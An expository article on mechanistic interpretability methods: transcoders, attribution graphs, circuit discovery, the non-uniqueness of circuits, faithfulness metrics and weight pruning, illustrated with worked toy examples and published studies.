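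A transcoder trained on the four-neuron network would probably learn just two features, for ReLU(x1) and ReLU(−x1). It is trained only on the network's inputs and outputs, so features for B and C would increase the sparsity penalty without making its output more accurate. But those two features describe the transcoder, and neurons B and C are still active in the original network.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a *cross-layer* transcoder to shorten paths. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each passing the same information to the next. The cross-layer version replaced these Copenhagen features with features in the first layer. Average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

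Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion.

### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's features gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but didn't give it a very high probability. The best replacement model had 10 million features, and its most likely token matched the original's half the time.

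That isn't good enough to explain a particular answer, so they build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add a fixed "error node", which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's imitation of it. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the factors by which the network rescales its residual stream. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because adding back the errors would make even a terrible transcoder match.

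The point of the freezing is to make direct effects between features linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_(s→t) = a_s · w_(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the linear weight from source to target. That weight adds up every route through attention heads and the residual stream that doesn't pass through another feature.

Suppose a prompt mentions Dallas, and the residual stream has just two numbers per token. (All the numbers here are invented.) A "Dallas" feature on the token "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.4). An attention head copies the result to the last token with an attention weight of 0.5. There, a "Texas" feature reads the direction (1, 0.5). The linear weight is

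w = 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4,

so the edge is A = 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The Texas feature also has other inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight to "Texas" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Country" feature | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Error node | fixed | fixed | 0.3 |
| Total input | | | 2.3 |

The edges add up exactly to the feature's total input. Anthropic's features then apply a threshold, leaving an input unchanged if it is above the threshold and otherwise setting it to zero. If the threshold is 1, the Texas feature's input of 2.3 gives an activation of 2.3. Without the 1.6 contributed by the Dallas feature, the input would be 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to zero. An edge therefore measures a contribution to the input but doesn't reliably predict what would happen if that contribution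 changed. The same is true of the input attribution scores that Bilodeau and colleagues examined.

The full graph has a node for each token of the prompt, each active feature, each error and each likely output. About a hundred features are active per token, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

### Pruning and grouping

A graph with millions of edges is too large to read, so a program selects the parts that matter. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the Dallas feature accounts for 1.6 out of 2.7, or 59%, of the influence on Texas. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. The program keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of all influence,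 then prunes the edges between them in a similar way, to about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and arbitrarily. The choice makes a large difference, as one prompt about an acronym shows. Completeness here is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining features and tokens explain.

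| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Tracing still requires finding the few parts that matter, because the graph has to be pruned, and pruning can keep the wrong parts. Suppose we treated the neurons of the four-neuron network as features and pruned the graph for the input (1, 1). The edges into the output from A, B and C are 2, 3 and −3. B and C together have 75% of the influence, and adding A would take the total past the default limit of 80%. Pruning would therefore keep B and C, which cancel, and drop A, which determines the answer.

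A transcoder would usually prevent this mistake, because B and C cancel within one layer and never show up in that layer's output. If B and C were in different layers, ordinary transcoders would have to reproduce both. A cross-layer transcoder could still represent both with one feature, whose contributions of +3 and −3 would add up to an edge of zero.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. Researchers therefore look at the texts that activate each feature, label it, and combine similar features into "supernodes". For example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered in an acronym task, so they could be combined. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that could replace human judgement.

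The last step is to test the graph on the original model by suppressing or boosting a group of features. With attention frozen, checking the direct effect of one feature on the next is too easy a test, because the graph and the experiment use the same vectors and the result will almost certainly match the prediction. A better test is to check whether the effects further along, especially on the model's output, are as expected. Researchers often have to push a feature to a negative value to see a clear change, probably because their features capture only part of the mechanism.

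### Two cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features.

In one case, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph contained a path for each. In the longer path, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin" features. The other path went directly from Dallas to Austin.

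Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because there would be no reason to expect that answer if the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin".

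The other case was a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active on the line break, before the second line had begun. These features also made the word "like" more probable in the middle of the line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

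When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words' features and boosted a "green" feature from another poem, the last word changed only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Input attribution could have shown that "grab it" affected the rhyme, but not that candidate rhymes were active before the line began. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder had no feature for the planned word.

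### How often does this work?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from impression rather than measurement, that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They warn that the published cases are successes and show only a small part of what the model does.

**Frozen attention.** Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the more interesting part, which is why the attention heads attended to that token. They did so because it follows the word "Aunt", as researchers had already found with older methods. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the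 model identified 1945 as correct.

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku reconstructs the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 22%. Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one stops there. In one example, a request for password-stealing software used scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious weakness for safety work because strange inputs are often the ones investigators most need to explain.

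A graph shows only active features, so it can leave out part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. If the model wrongly answers a question about a familiar name, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph won't show them. Researchers can find such features by comparing two prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they first need to suspect that the feature is missing.

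Ameisen and colleagues trace paths one prompt at a time. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They would like weights between features that hold for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Restricting the analysis to features involved in two-digit addition produced a readable general circuit. Even there, the researchers had mislabelled some features until they plotted them against all 10,000 possible sums, and they point out that no such check exists for features involved in, for example, refusing a request.

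### Does the substitute work like the original?

A transcoder may produce the right outputs by the wrong method. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The two models diverged much more over the following layers. However, influence in the graph predicted fairly well how much removing one feature would affect another, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts.

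*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training pushes cross-layer transcoders towards a different method from the one the network uses. Its main evidence is a toy network that evaluates a logical formula in several steps. Because the researchers know how this network works, they can check whether the transcoder reproduces those steps. The transcoder gave the right answers but replaced the chain of steps with direct links from input to output.

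The training penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use shows why this can happen. For each feature, it is

λ · tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a),

where a is the activation, ‖W_dec‖ is the combined length of everything the feature writes to all layers, and λ and c are constants. Suppose a computation has two steps, and each step writes a vector of length 1. Two features with an activation of 1 have a total length of 2. One early feature that writes both vectors has a length of only √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so it is cheaper. If the penalty is near its maximum, writing the second vector costs almost nothing, whereas a second active feature doubles the price. Skipping the intermediate step therefore pays whenever the early feature can predict the final result well enough.

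The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the general problem. In their Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph hid. They hoped to limit the problem by using varied training data and by making the transcoder match every layer, not just the final output.

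Going back to ordinary transcoders wouldn't fully solve the problem, because they were about as faithful as cross-layer ones in the perturbation tests. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes a one-layer toy network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using one active neuron for each non-zero number. If the same list keeps recurring in the training data, a transcoder can use fewer active features by giving that list its own feature, which memorises the answer that the network computes with a general rule.

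Interventions protect against some of these errors better than others. The swap from Texas to California worked in the original model, so the Texas step is not just an artifact of the transcoder. But an intervention can only test a step that somebody has found, so it won't reveal one that the transcoder skipped. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is less certain than the path through Texas, because a transcoder that skipped a step would produce the same direct link.

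The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on a known mechanism. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had found MLP neurons that make later years more probable and earlier years less probable, depending on the year in the prompt. Using a transcoder with about 590,000 features, Goodfire also found features that favour larger numbers, without the laborious experiments that the original study needed.

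The details matched less well. Some of the most influential features favoured large numbers almost regardless of the year in the prompt. Others looked like entries in a lookup table. One was active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. One fairly influential feature even favoured smaller numbers. Another favoured even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", as if it stood for opposites in general. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and its researchers suggest that combining many prompts might have given a cleaner result. The replication shows that the method finds relevant features quickly, but someone with only the transcoder might well conclude that GPT-2 uses a collection of special cases, whereas Hanna and colleagues found a more general rule.

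### Extensions and open tools

Attention is the most obvious gap to fill. A head's attention score depends on two tokens, the one attending and the one attended to, so researchers can split the score into contributions from pairs of features, one on each token. This is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Kamath and colleagues worked on this kind of attribution in 2025, but it hasn't become standard. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) still freezes attention and lists attention attribution as a next step.

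CLT-Forge is a free library for training cross-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues used it to train one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. It builds on earlier public tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that draws attribution graphs for popular open models and a website for exploring them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations jointly replicated and extended the original work. Other researchers have begun to draw attribution graphs between components of the weights, which requires no substitute layer.

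Researchers have also applied the method beyond text. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained ordinary transcoders on Gemma-3-4B, a model that accepts both images and text. They found that features combining what something looks like with what it means appear only in the higher layers. However, they ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so a successful intervention shows that the graph describes this substitute but is weaker evidence about the original. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image model kept its ability to classify images without task-specific training after cross-layer transcoders replaced its MLPs. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, apply the same idea to models that predict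 the structure and function of proteins.

Reading the graphs still takes a lot of manual work. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) try to reduce it by editing a single fact in the model and comparing the graphs from before and after. For example, they change the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then select the features whose role has changed. In tests on 24 such edits, boosting the selected features in the unedited model raised the new answer's score more than boosting the same number of the most influential features in the graph. For suppressing the old answer, the most influential features worked as well or better.

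Their experiments also showed that a transcoder is closely tied to the exact weights it was trained on. When one fact was edited in the model, the share of the computation that the transcoder could trace all the way back to the prompt typically fell by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for prompts about that fact, but hardly changed for prompts about related facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model didn't reverse the drop.

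## Does a behaviour have a single circuit?

Edge Pruning found about 1,550 connections that were enough for a large model to evaluate Boolean expressions, but a different set might have worked just as well. In statistics, an unknown quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 5, we can't identify either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks and asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests.

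### Testing every circuit in a tiny network

Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit by cutting away everything outside it. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

Next, they tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if you could always tell the gate's correct value from the neuron's activation. The average circuit had about 536 valid readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

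They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm computed "A or B" and "not both" and combined the two. The other computed "A without B" and "B without A". An algorithm passed only if copying an intermediate value into it from another input changed the output in the same way as copying the corresponding activations into the network. This is a demanding causal test, like the swap from Texas to California. Both algorithms passed, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

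Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only in parts that don't affect the output. In the four-neuron network, A and D give the right output with or without the cancelling pair. Choosing the smallest circuit excludes such unnecessary parts. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

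The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, though only up to about four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so toy networks with spare capacity may exaggerate the problem. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. If its earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

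### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Williams and colleagues, among others, argue that several explanations of a network can all be correct because they describe it at different levels. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they fixed both the behaviour and the type of explanation in advance, so the explanations they found were competing answers to the same question.

Circuits made of different parts may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this for circuits found by varying the inputs while keeping the task the same.

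Méloux and colleagues see two options. We could accept any explanation that lets us predict or control the network, or we could tighten the criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving anything out. They admit that we may never find a unique explanation, since even classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

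The pragmatic answer works for some purposes but not all. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability from a model needs to know about every circuit that can produce it, because disabling one may leave another working.

### How hard is it to find a particular circuit?

Nobody can test every circuit in a large network. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and even these 156 components have about 10^47 possible subsets. A clever algorithm might not need to try them all, so Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard the search is in principle. They define three main kinds of circuit, all made of neurons in an MLP:

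- A *sufficient* circuit reproduces the behaviour on its own.
- A *minimal* sufficient circuit contains no smaller sufficient circuit. It need not be the smallest in the network, since another minimal circuit may have fewer neurons.
- A *necessary* circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it breaks them all.

Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit only has to work on one input. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. Finding a minimal circuit below a given size is also NP-complete, and finding a small necessary circuit is at least as hard. These problems remain hard even in shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation to the smallest sufficient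 circuit, under standard assumptions. Finding a circuit that works on *every* possible input is harder still.

Adolfi and colleagues did identify an easier problem, finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit. This is a circuit that is sufficient and includes at least one neuron that the circuit is known to need, though its other neurons may be useless. An efficient algorithm can always find such a circuit for a given input. They suggest that ACDC, the program that removes connections one at a time, does roughly this, which would explain why its circuits are often useful but not minimal.

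A worst-case result means that no efficient method will succeed on every network. The search could still be quick on a particular trained network if its structure makes the problem easy. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility, although they think the evidence so far is against it. The one-input problems can also be translated into logic puzzles for which good general-purpose solvers exist. But more computing power would not make explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues had enough to test every circuit, and they found 85 that passed.

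### Faithfulness scores change with the test

For larger networks, researchers usually look for one circuit and measure its faithfulness. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Kevin Wang and colleagues found it by hand. To measure its faithfulness, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages. The model kept 87% of its preference for "Mary" over "John".

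Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test with small changes. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one version to a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit.

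The result even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preference is 2 on both. If we average first, the circuit keeps 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. If we calculate the percentages first, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

Two tests can require different circuits even when both are reasonable, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. They consider a tiny transformer, built by a compiler, that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so under this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the position and breaks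 the calculation, so under this test it is. The choice of test therefore determines whether working out the position counts as part of the task.

The same thing happens in ordinary language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons that mattered when Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model relies on these neurons to answer, but there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city.

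### Comparing methods for finding circuits

If the test partly determines the circuit, researchers can only compare methods by fixing the test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, fixed the tasks, the models and the altered prompt that goes with each original. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

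where m is the preference for the right answer over the altered prompt's answer, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. They calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plot it against size. The *performance ratio* is the area under this curve, and it rewards circuits that do the task well. The *model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, and it rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes.

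The table gives results for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, including two later entries from a competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Model distance (0 is best) | Performance ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, averages as replacements | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.03 | 1.20 |
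| The same with integrated gradients on the inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Hybrid of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Filtering out connections with unstable effects | 0.02 | 1.89 |

All of these methods do better than random circuits, which have a model distance of 0.75. The version with integrated gradients did best on average across the original benchmark. In the competition, the hybrid was strongest on performance and the filtering method on distance. The hybrid must choose different connections for the two measures, because circuits with its average faithfulness of 243% would be at least 1.43 away from the model, which is more than its reported distance.

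Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against the right answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, edge attribution patching scored 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with altered prompts, whereas altered prompts did better in the table. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the method with the best faithfulness score isn't always the best at finding the mechanism.

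Newer comparisons support the same conclusion. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), six algorithms searched for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. One algorithm got a perfect score when everything outside its circuit was set to zero, but its top attention heads included none of those in the hand-found circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) covers 1,680 circuits from four methods and fourteen tasks, and reports that when two circuits are the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score can do worse on new data.

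### Do repeated searches agree?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for the task with Mary and John, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,500 connections. Each picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by twenty searches from different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

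Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible subsets of connections. Each connection adds something to the output, and there are so many subsets that very different ones add up to nearly the same total. Small differences in the total don't matter as long as the right name still scores highest.

However, requiring only that the right name stays ahead is a loose criterion. Suppose we only require the four-neuron network's output to be positive on (1, 1). Neuron A alone gives 2 and neuron B alone gives 3, so both pass, even though B's contribution always cancels in the full network. If the output has to be exactly 2, B fails. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect with Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when they trained it only to choose the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The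 stricter criterion ruled out many alternatives but still didn't leave a single circuit.

A path of three connections picks the right name 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Testing one connection at a time would therefore miss all three.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would agree on the circuit behind a behaviour. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the same model and task, taking every option from published software, and just under half produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%. He then described each circuit's location and size in a short statement, like those a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of statements disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement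 placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

Differences in size explain part of this, since a circuit of 10 connections inside one of 1,000 overlaps with it by only 1%. Among circuits of the same size, the layers still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. Mahale also found that the circuits were hardly more similar in function than by chance, so we can't dismiss these disagreements as different descriptions of one mechanism.

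Results are much more stable when the settings stay fixed and only the examples change. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), circuits from three random samples overlapped by 80% to 100% in each of four models. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports overlaps of 58% and 77% for two behaviours of Gemma-2-2B, and interventions based on the different circuits had similar effects. Some of the remaining variation is sampling noise. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, circuits became more stable as the number of examples grew. Changing the wording is a bigger problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits.

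A circuit can be consistent and still explain a particular behaviour poorly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared six tasks in five models. Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were highly consistent, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

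Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz tried similar two-step questions on three smaller models, replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a question about the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing those of random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the preference. These included 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming.

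A confident model may have fewer separate ways to fail and more separate circuits that are sufficient for its answer. If two neurons each add 2 to a score that has to exceed 3, removing either one breaks the answer. If the score only has to exceed 1, either neuron can sustain the answer alone, and we have to remove both to break it.

### Can we trace first and decide what matters later?

Once we have chosen the units, we can calculate how much each one contributes to the next in a forward pass, so we can follow a path without deciding what matters. But when we call part of a network a circuit, we claim that the rest doesn't matter for the behaviour. To test that claim, we have to choose the inputs, the replacement activations, the output to measure and an acceptable error. Each of these choices can change which circuit passes, so finding a circuit requires deciding what counts as relevant.

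That doesn't make circuits arbitrary. In the tiny transformers that Miller and colleagues studied, three search algorithms all recovered the right circuit perfectly once the search used the same kind of ablation as the definition of the right circuit. A stricter criterion can also settle cases that a loose one leaves open. If the four-neuron network's output only has to stay positive on (1, 1), the combinations that pass (ignoring D, which is inactive) are A alone, B alone, A with B, and A with B and C. Only the last two meet the standard of Bushnaq and colleagues, that removing any combination of the excluded neurons must do no harm. The smaller of these is A with B, so this standard gives a single smallest circuit, which includes B even though B and C cancel.

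## How few weights matter?

When researchers claim that only a few of a network's weights matter, they could mean that:

- we can delete most of the weights without loss;
- we only have to change a few to teach the network something new;
- a few carry a given behaviour;
- a few hold everything the network knows.

The answers can be very different even for the network with four hidden neurons. Four of its twelve weights are enough to produce every output, and two are enough when x1 is positive. To make the network compute 2·|x1| instead, we only have to change one weight, D's output weight, from 1 to 2.

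### Deleting weights

The simplest way to prune a network is to delete its smallest weights. In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed estimating how much each deletion would raise the network's error on its training data, much as Mozer and Smolensky had done for whole units. If each weight u_i changes by a small amount δu_i, the error E changes by

δE = Σ_i g_i·δu_i + ½ Σ_i h_ii·δu_i² + ½ Σ_(i≠j) h_ij·δu_i·δu_j + higher-order terms.

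Here g_i is the slope of the error as weight i changes, h_ii is its curvature (how fast that slope changes), and h_ij measures how the effect of changing weight i depends on weight j.

Le Cun and colleagues keep only the curvature term. They assume that training has reached a minimum of the error, where all the slopes are zero, and that the error is close to quadratic there, so the higher-order terms are negligible. They also assume that deleting several weights raises the error by the sum of the separate increases, which removes the h_ij terms. Deleting a weight means changing it by −u_i, so its estimated importance, or *saliency*, is

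s_i = ½·h_ii·u_i².

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 8 has a saliency of ½ × 8 × 0.1² = 0.04. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.02 has a saliency of ½ × 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so the smaller weight has 16 times the saliency of the larger one.

Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten zip codes. Deleting weights by saliency did much less damage than deleting them by size. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters (60%) with almost no change in performance. Without retraining, their formula predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions, then underestimated it, partly because the h_ij terms were no longer negligible.

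The method also misses those terms in the four-neuron network. Suppose the input is (1, 1), the correct output is 2, and the error is half the squared difference between the two. Each active neuron's output weight then has a curvature of 1. The output weights of B and C, 3 and −3, have saliencies of 4.5 each, while A's has a saliency of 2. Optimal Brain Damage would therefore delete A's before B's or C's. For B and C together, the h_ij terms come to 1 × (−3) × 3 = −9, which cancels the two saliencies, so the predicted increase in error from removing both is correctly zero.

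Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept these terms and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. But the number of terms grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the zip code network has over 6 million terms, and a language model with 8 billion parameters would have about 6 × 10^19.

Successful pruning raised the question of whether the deleted weights had ever been needed. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed that a large network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that could have learned the task equally well by itself. They called this the *lottery ticket hypothesis*. To find such a subnetwork, or "winning ticket", they trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values and trained again. In small image classifiers, winning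 tickets often had less than a fifth of the original weights. However, they could only identify a winning ticket by first training the whole network.

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so researchers usually try to prune it without retraining. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, who could delete 30% to 50% of the weights in trained transformers by removing the smallest ones. Performance collapsed once pruning passed a sharp threshold, but up to that point this simple method worked at least as well as lottery ticket methods, which take more computation.

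Wanda, from *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives, then deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Wanda is closely related to Optimal Brain Damage. If we measure the error at the output of a single linear layer, the curvature of the error with respect to a weight is the average square of that weight's input, so both methods rank the weights feeding a given output in the same order.

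Deleting half the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would still leave 4 billion to explain. The pruned model may also work differently inside. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares sparse autoencoders trained on three small language models before and after pruning up to 60% of the models' weights. In 15 of 17 conditions, the more often a feature was active, the less likely it was to survive. An explanation of the pruned model might therefore not apply to the original.

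### One weight that can ruin a model

Some individual weights are indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in an early MLP of Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). The table compares this with deleting 7,000 other weights, some of them larger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

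| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight produces one very large activation, which the residual stream carries through all the later layers at the same size, whatever the prompt. Restoring this activation after deleting the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the weight's effect. The weight also makes common words such as "the" less likely. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

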